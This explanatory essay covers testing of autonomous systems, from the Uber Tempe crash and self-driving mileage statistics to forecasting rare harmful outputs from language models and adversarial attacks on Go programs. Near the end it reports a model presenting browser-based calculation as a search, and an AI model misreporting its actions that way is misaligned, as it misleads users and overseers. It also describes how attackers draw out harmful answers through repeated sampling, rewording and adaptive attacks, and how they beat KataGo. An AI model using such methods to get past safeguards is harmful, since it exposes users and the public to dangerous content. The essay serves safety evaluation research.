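On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat as a backup. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road about 380 feet from the nearest pedestrian crossing. People cross roads away from crossings every day, and nobody had set up this scene to fool the software.

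The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor data and video. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash, often in steps of a tenth of a second.

### How the software predicted movement

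The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Uber's software combined their signals and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recent positions and from a goal that was typical for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally got the goal of continuing along that lane.

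Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using its earlier positions, as if a new object had just appeared. It gave objects in the "other" class no goal and treated them as stationary. Pedestrians had no goal either unless they were near a crossing. The software could still work out from a pedestrian's measured speed that they were crossing the road, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

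### The last six seconds

The car was going about 44 mph in the right-hand lane when the woman started crossing from the left. The table lists the software's classifications and predictions.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
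| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, and the software tracked her until the crash. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the history showing that she was crossing the road. When it kept one class long enough to build up some history, it combined that history with the goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the car's lane for that to work, and the software first registered an emergency.

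The driving system in Uber's test car never classified the woman the car hit as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crossing and to a design that did not consider jaywalkers, though it also says identifying objects is challenging for any such system.

Her movement was simple enough that the software could have predicted it without classifying her. The road's measurements put the start of the left lane about 20 feet from the central median. She was 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact and entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, so she was moving at about 6 feet per second. At that speed she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact, which is almost exactly what happened. A straight line through her first few positions would have revealed the danger when the car was 243 feet away, and the car could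 have stopped in about 140 feet even within the software's limits on hard braking.

### The braking delay and the operator

The software could slow the car by at most 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the brakes could achieve on that road. It also kept braking from building up faster than 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator during that second. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently.

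When the one-second delay ended, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. The design did not allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. In Tempe the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. The car covered about 73 feet in the last 1.2 seconds. If it had started braking at once, with the same limit on how fast braking could build up, it would have reached her position at about 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 23 mph. Slowing down would also have given her a little more time to get out of the way.

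The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on, varying the woman's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

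Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

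The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. As the software improves, operators see fewer failures that remind them to watch the road, so a human backup tends to become less reliable just when the remaining failures are the unusual ones.

### What Uber changed

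Uber's software could not give a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crossing, although Uber knew about jaywalkers. The company's training course for operators used motorised dummies to simulate them, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

After the crash, Uber added that goal. The software also began to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even when it could not avoid the collision. Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second operator back in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 290 feet, started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided the collision.

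By then, the engineers knew exactly which scene the software had to handle. The new goal helps only with pedestrians who cross in unexpected places. Keeping an object's earlier positions is a more general fix, because it works for any moving object the software has trouble classifying, including kinds nobody has thought of. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a speed of 25 mph.

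### How many miles would be enough

One possible remedy is to do more test driving before trusting the software. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had gone well with the same software, by the rule of three we could only have concluded, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 1 in 17,000 trips. Operators who took over whenever a jaywalker appeared may also have hidden what the software would have done on its own.

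*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) works out how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to be compared with human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least this safe, by the same calculation as the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

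That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet five times as safe as human drivers would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for more demanding questions. To estimate a rate to within 20%, testers need to observe about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. To show that a fleet is better than human drivers, they need

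n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

Here H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The test takes more miles when the difference between H and λ is smaller.

| What the test should show | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
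| The fleet's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| An improvement of 20% over human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before selling them. They recommended adding simulations, scenario tests, pilot projects, and rules that could change as evidence came in.

### What driverless fleets have shown since

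In 2016 Google's self-driving fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported a total of over 220 million in March, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter and has very probably passed 275 million since June.

But the 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 275 million miles. A fleet could have two or fewer over that distance, and its death rate would still be very uncertain. At its current pace, Waymo would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion miles, although it is growing and a much safer fleet would need fewer miles.

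The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93. The comparison uses human crash rates for similar streets in the same cities. It doesn't cover freeways, and Quartz says Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

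*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, points out that companies have to report crashes to the US government but not mileage. Outside researchers therefore depend on the mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. The IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had a higher rate than human drivers in only one of the four areas, Austin. Waymo's own figures for crashes with injuries in Austin, up to June 2026, show a rate 84% below the human one.

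Crash statistics also omit some unusual situations that driverless cars can handle badly. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data, which record collisions. Waymo could therefore have an excellent crash rate and still be unprepared for such emergencies.

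A December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its mileage were the only thing known about it. No company would put a car on the road without taking many precautions, so the question is how much the miles add to the confidence people already had. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence. The Tempe crash shows the difficulty, because 50,000 trips could easily have made people confident in software that made no provision for jaywalkers.

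### Testing combinations of conditions

Engineers can list the conditions that might matter and test them on purpose, instead of waiting for unusual scenes to turn up. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Combinatorial interaction testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination within each small group of conditions, instead of every combination of all 20.

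With three conditions, four tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | After dark | Person has a bicycle | No crossing nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of answers. A fault that appears whenever a person with a bicycle is away from a crossing would show up in test 2. But none of the tests combines all three conditions present in Tempe, so they would miss a fault that needed all three. Covering every three-way combination would take all eight possible tests.

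The savings grow quickly as the list gets longer. For 20 conditions, eight tests still cover every pair. One way to build these tests is to give each condition a different column of eight digits, one for each test, with 1 meaning that the condition is present. Every column starts with 0 and has exactly four 1s in the remaining seven places. There are 35 such columns, which is enough for all 20 conditions.

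For any two columns, both conditions are absent in the first test. The columns differ but have the same number of 1s, so each has a 1 somewhere the other has a 0, which covers the two cases where only one condition is present. Any two sets of four places chosen from seven overlap, so at least one test has both conditions present.

Larger combinations need more tests, but far fewer than a million. There are 2,480,640 ways to choose six of the 20 conditions and set each one to yes or no. A random test has a 1 in 64 chance of including any given combination. After 1,000 random tests, an average of about 0.4 combinations are still missing. Since this average is below one, at least one set of 1,000 tests must cover them all. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a tool that it says generates all two-way to six-way combinations in test sets that are practical for most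 applications.

### Why small combinations are often enough

The method works only if each failure depends on just a few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found this to be true of software failures in several fields. They reasoned that if no fault needs more than n conditions to trigger it, testing every combination of n conditions is effectively as good as testing everything. According to a NIST project page, *Automated Combinatorial Testing for Software*, their study examined faults in a large distributed database system.

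Later work found that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables, according to NIST's *Our Research Program*. Many involved only one or two, but testing only pairs can still miss a lot of failures. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of software that planned spacecraft operations, in which testing all pairs found over 80% of the bugs in some parts of the program but only about half in others.

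The limit of six is based on past failures and is unproven, but it makes sense for software that people write by hand. A programmer might write "if the tank is full and the valve is shut, stop the pump", and a mistake in that rule appears when those two conditions hold, whatever the values of the other variables. Rules that depend on seven or more conditions at once are rarer, and so are the bugs in them.

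Parts of Uber's software fitted this pattern. The missing goal concerned pedestrians with no crossing nearby, so a test that combined those two conditions might well have exposed the omission. Combinatorial testing can therefore be useful for self-driving cars, particularly for the rules that turn a recognised object into a decision.

### What a list leaves out

The tests cover only the conditions on the list. Suppose a 21st condition matters, but nobody thinks of it and it happens to be absent from every test. Even if the engineers ran all 1,048,576 combinations of the other 20, they would have tested only half of the real possibilities, and none in which the 21st condition was present.

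Engineers could easily have overlooked the repeated reclassification in Tempe. When they list road scenes, they think of darkness, bicycles and crossings. They are less likely to include the software changing an object's class several times in four seconds, because that is the software's response and not part of the street. A track test with a dummy and a bicycle might have revealed the problem, but only if the dummy was as hard for the software to classify as the woman was.

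Kuhn and colleagues also limit their claim to variables with a small set of discrete values. Walking speed and crossing angle vary continuously, so testers have to pick a few values and hope the software behaves similarly in between. Volvo simulated 20 crossings of the same kind, and small changes in speed and angle determined whether the car hit the woman.

The method fails more completely when a decision depends on thousands of values together, as in the neural networks that recognise objects in camera images. In the earlier linear example, an attacker could shift a classifier's score by 9.6 by changing all 3,072 values of a small photograph, with each value contributing 0.00314. Changing six values would shift the score by only 0.019. If the wrong answer required a shift of 5, at least 1,593 values would have to change in the right directions, so no combination of six would cause the failure.

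Covering every six-way combination for that photograph would also take at least 17⁶, or about 24 million, tests, because each value could take 17 levels within the attacker's limit. If the testers filled in the other 3,066 values at random, the score would typically move by only about 0.1. All of these tests could pass, and an attacker with the gradient could still find a failing image in one step.

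## Language models: predicting failures too rare to appear in tests

A language model that passes every safety test can still fail regularly in use, because the public sends it far more queries than its developer could test. If one query in a million produces a harmful answer and the model receives a million queries a day, it will give one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

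Real services are much busier. By mid-2025, users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, the same failure rate would produce 2,500 harmful answers a day. By the rule of three, showing that failures average less than one a day would take about 7.5 billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of ChatGPT messages.

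OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test an unreleased model on real conversations. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count how often the new answers misbehave. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and the median forecast of how often a misbehaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. But the method cannot measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million answers has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million, but would occur about 250 times a day in a service handling 2.5 billion messages daily.

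To learn about failures too rare to appear in tests, researchers measure how close a model comes to failing on each test query, instead of only recording whether it failed.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request today may give a harmful answer to it tomorrow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 undisguised harmful requests from a public benchmark to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They first collected one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most probable next token, and then 10,000 answers per request, with the model choosing tokens at random according to its own probabilities. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

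| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232. The model looked exactly as safe as Qwen2.5-7B after a single try, but after 10,000 tries the two differed by ten percentage points.

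With so many answers, even a very accurate judge could distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag on each request. The judge seems to have been more accurate than that on Olmo's answers. It flagged none of the 10,000 answers for 82% of the requests, which would be very unlikely unless its false-alarm rate was below about 1 in 50,000 for most requests. Other models may word their refusals in ways that cause more false alarms, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

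If a request produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, that may not matter much when one person asks once, but it matters more when thousands of people ask or when one person uses a program to keep asking. Someone who repeats the request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### Importance sampling

The experiment took more than three million answers per model for only 313 requests. Angell and colleagues reduced the computation needed with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. The method draws samples from a different source in which the event is common, then corrects for the difference.

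In this case the source is a second version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often. For each answer x that the second version produces, the researchers calculate how probable x was under each version. They then give x the weight

weight(x) = probability of x under the original model / probability of x under the unsafe version

The original model's estimated failure rate is the sum of the harmful answers' weights divided by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

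Suppose there are just two kinds of harmful answer, A and B, with these invented probabilities:

| | Original model | Unsafe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00009 | 0.30 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.00001 | 0.20 | 0.00005 |

The true failure rate of the original model is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer at all. With 500 answers from the unsafe version, there would be about 150 of kind A and 100 of kind B. The estimate is then

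(150 × 0.0003 + 100 × 0.00005) / 500 = 0.0001

which is the right answer. The counts of 150 and 100 would vary a little from run to run, but the estimate would rarely be off by more than about 15%.

The reduction in sampling is smaller in practice than in this example, because there are a huge number of possible harmful answers and their weights vary widely. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. They could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

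The method can go wrong when the unsafe version rarely gives an answer that the original model sometimes gives. Suppose the example also included a third kind of harmful answer, C, with a probability of 0.0001 under both versions. Each C answer would have a weight of 1, and the true failure rate would double to 0.0002. In 95% of runs, none of the 500 answers would be of kind C, so the estimate would stay near 0.0001, half the true rate. In the other 5%, a single C answer would add 1/500, or 0.002, making the estimate about ten times too high. The estimates are still guaranteed to be correct on average, but nearly all of them would be too low.

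Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request. This check works well for failure rates of 1 in 100 but poorly for 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 answers would then contain only one harmful answer on average, and none 37% of the time. They also excluded from the comparison any request for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answers. One of their estimates, for Phi-4, is 5 × 10⁻¹², which would take hundreds of billions of answers to check directly.

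The researchers also needed the weights of the models they tested, both to build the unsafe version and to calculate the probabilities. Developers can therefore use the method on their own models, but outside auditors cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a chat window.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate for one query at a time, but developers also need to know about queries nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict the highest failure rate among those untested queries.

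The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. A developer can measure this risk for 1,000 test queries but wants to know it for a million.

Elicitation probabilities are hard to extrapolate directly, because they may range from one in a billion to nearly one. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

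ψ = −log(−log p)

The inner part, −log p, is the surprisal of the behaviour. Taking the logarithm again and reversing the sign gives a score that rises as the behaviour becomes more likely. With natural logarithms, p = 0.000001 has a score of −2.63, p = 0.01 has −1.53, and p = 0.5 has 0.37. The score rises without limit as p approaches 1, so a forecast cannot give a probability above 1.

The next step is to rank the test queries by score and look at the ten highest. In a set of 1,000 queries, about 1 query in 1,000 can be expected to match or beat the highest score, and about 1 in 100 the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues plot the logarithm of this fraction against the score and fit a straight line by least squares:

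log(fraction of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that only one query in n should exceed. This means setting the left side to −log n, which gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

They then convert this score back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the highest elicitation probability is 0.0001, the tenth highest is 0.000001, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The line then has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and the highest score rises by 0.405 each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

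| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 0.065 |

If the developer had collected only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the test would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers. The forecast is that a million queries will include one that draws the harmful answer 6.5% of the time. A user who sent that query 20 times would have about a 74% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

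Small changes in the test results can change the forecast a lot. If the tenth-highest probability had been 0.00001 instead of 0.000001, the line would have risen more slowly, and the forecast for a million queries would have been 0.9% instead of 6.5%.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three standard patterns. In the upper tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the fraction of scores above a given value falls in a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues give some intuition for why elicitation scores might follow this pattern, but this assumption has to be checked against data.

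A deployment can also be risky when no single query is. The chance of at least one failure in n queries, with one answer to each, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the chance that at least one of them produces the behavior is again 63%. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk and forecast it from the same line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

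Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each one, they had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out a particular piece of harmful information. They then made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared each forecast with the actual worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

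The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. The researchers compared their method with a log-normal one, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the bell curve in 72%. The bell curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, which may be a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. Underestimates are the more serious error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

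The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50 for the line and 250 for the bell curve. If 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by an average factor of more than 2,000. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was always below 0.02. The line's average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

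The main experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, because a computer can calculate that without sampling answers. But the model could give the same information in other words, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of producing an answer with that term.

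Angell and colleagues point out that importance sampling could make such realistic measurements possible with less computation, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same suggestion for its own estimation method. In a similar test, Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded versions of their requests to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting the results for new requests.

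Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because they needed real results to compare their forecasts with. Going from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT's traffic would mean extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million.

### When the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

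This is surprising, because Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this to how the method places the highest scores on the graph. It treats the top score among 1,000 queries as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale such a score is on average closer to a one-in-1,800 event. This error hardly affects the tenth-highest score, so the method underestimates the range of rarity that the ten scores cover, and the forecast rises too quickly.

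Other errors can outweigh this one. The true relationship may be a curve. A straight line will be too low if scores rise faster and faster as queries get rarer, and too high if they level off.

The test set may also lack a rare kind of query that is much more dangerous than the others. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately hard to resist, but 0.32% came from an automated search for prompts that would break the model. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The ten highest test scores therefore usually contain no information about the most dangerous prompts. This can happen even when the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution.

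To make forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test group and a large deployment group, forecast the highest scores in the large group from the small one, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. On new passwords, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that training a model to do well on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the real risk, so developers should check the result with measurements that the training did not use.

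### When the queries change

The forecasts assume that later queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They suggest building test sets from past usage, which should work if people keep asking similar things.

OpenAI ran simulations using conversations from an earlier model to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

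To find the cause of the errors, the researchers repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own release, so that changes in what users asked could not contribute. Most of the large errors remained, and these came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, the change in conversations would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold in any category.

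So ordinary queries changed little between these releases, at least in ways that affected fairly common failures. Rare failures are harder to assess because a tiny change in the mix of queries can matter a great deal. Suppose that after release, two queries in every million are of a new kind that always makes the model fail. A sample of 1,000 queries would almost certainly include none of them, but a deployment of a million would have an 86% chance of including at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum proved more generally that two distributions can be almost identical by two standard measures and still have very different worst cases.

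The estimated failure rate can therefore depend on the choice of test distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often 12 models give far too long an answer and how often ten of them repeat themselves endlessly. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It finds the prompts that produce the longest answers, generates similar prompts, keeps those that produce the longest answers, and repeats the process. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages, the final event has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The method needs as few as 200 answers and no access to the model's weights.

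The researchers built the artificial distribution of prompts with the help of another language model. When they used a different model to build it, the estimated probabilities changed substantially. They advise using the figures to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often real users will see the behaviour.

The wording of a request can greatly affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 versions of each harmful request, with the same meaning and no attempt to trick the model being tested. The chance of a harmful answer often differed between versions by several orders of magnitude. In a sample of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer at least once in 100 tries to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% when the worst of the 25 versions of each request was used.

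A user who happens to choose one of these versions is drawing from a distribution that a developer could sample, but someone who tries all 25 and keeps the best one is not. An attacker who adapts each attempt to the last may quickly find a query that random sampling would almost never produce, as in the earlier example of the 100-bit string. A developer warned by a forecast could retrain the model or block the most dangerous prompts, but blocking rules have their own limits, and an attacker can adapt to either measure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero on fixed or weak tests. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

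## Go programs: retraining on known attacks

A developer who finds a failure can add examples of it to the training data and retrain the model. The board game Go is a good test of this remedy because the best Go programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and one known attack is simple enough for people to learn. Even so, programs retrained on examples of that attack have kept losing to new versions of it.

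### How KataGo chooses a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group removes the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent can never fill both. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are safe. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program can look up the best move for each one.

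KataGo is a free, open-source Go program created by David Wu. Wu explains in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a March 2026 interview with Go Magic, that KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a list of plausible next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. A search then tries those moves, the replies to them, and so on, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of visits measures how much the program searches before each move, and one visit is roughly one position examined.

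KataGo's network plays better with search than without it, and its training uses this difference. The program plays against itself, searching at every move, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. This cycle, called self-play, needs no human examples.

### The ring attack

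Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights, so it couldn't compute gradients as attacks on image classifiers do. Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as the attacker started to win.

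The first attacker the researchers trained got KataGo to pass while behind on points, which let the attacker pass too and end the game. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But when they trained a new attacker against KataGo with this rule, it learned a more serious attack, which they called the cyclic attack.

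The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo's stones join up into a ring around this group, and the attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which has few liberties and no good defense. But KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, so the program plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring. For most of the game, the network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often doesn't drop sharply until one move before the capture.

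The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of games. With only 50 games played at that setting, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

The attacker is otherwise bad at Go, and amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo beat it easily. People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

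### Adding attack positions by hand

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as Go players sent in more examples. By May 2023, the retrained network won all 50 test games against the original attacker, even when limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, this time against retrained networks. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

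Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked two later versions of KataGo. Against the network of December 2023, one of their attackers won 91% of games at 512 visits with a trick that did not involve rings. Most Go rules forbid any move that would recreate an earlier board position, because otherwise games could go on forever. The attacker set up a position in which KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones and then needed to capture one back. The rule made that recapture illegal, which saved a group of the attacker's stones that had been effectively lost. A human would not offer the two stones. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

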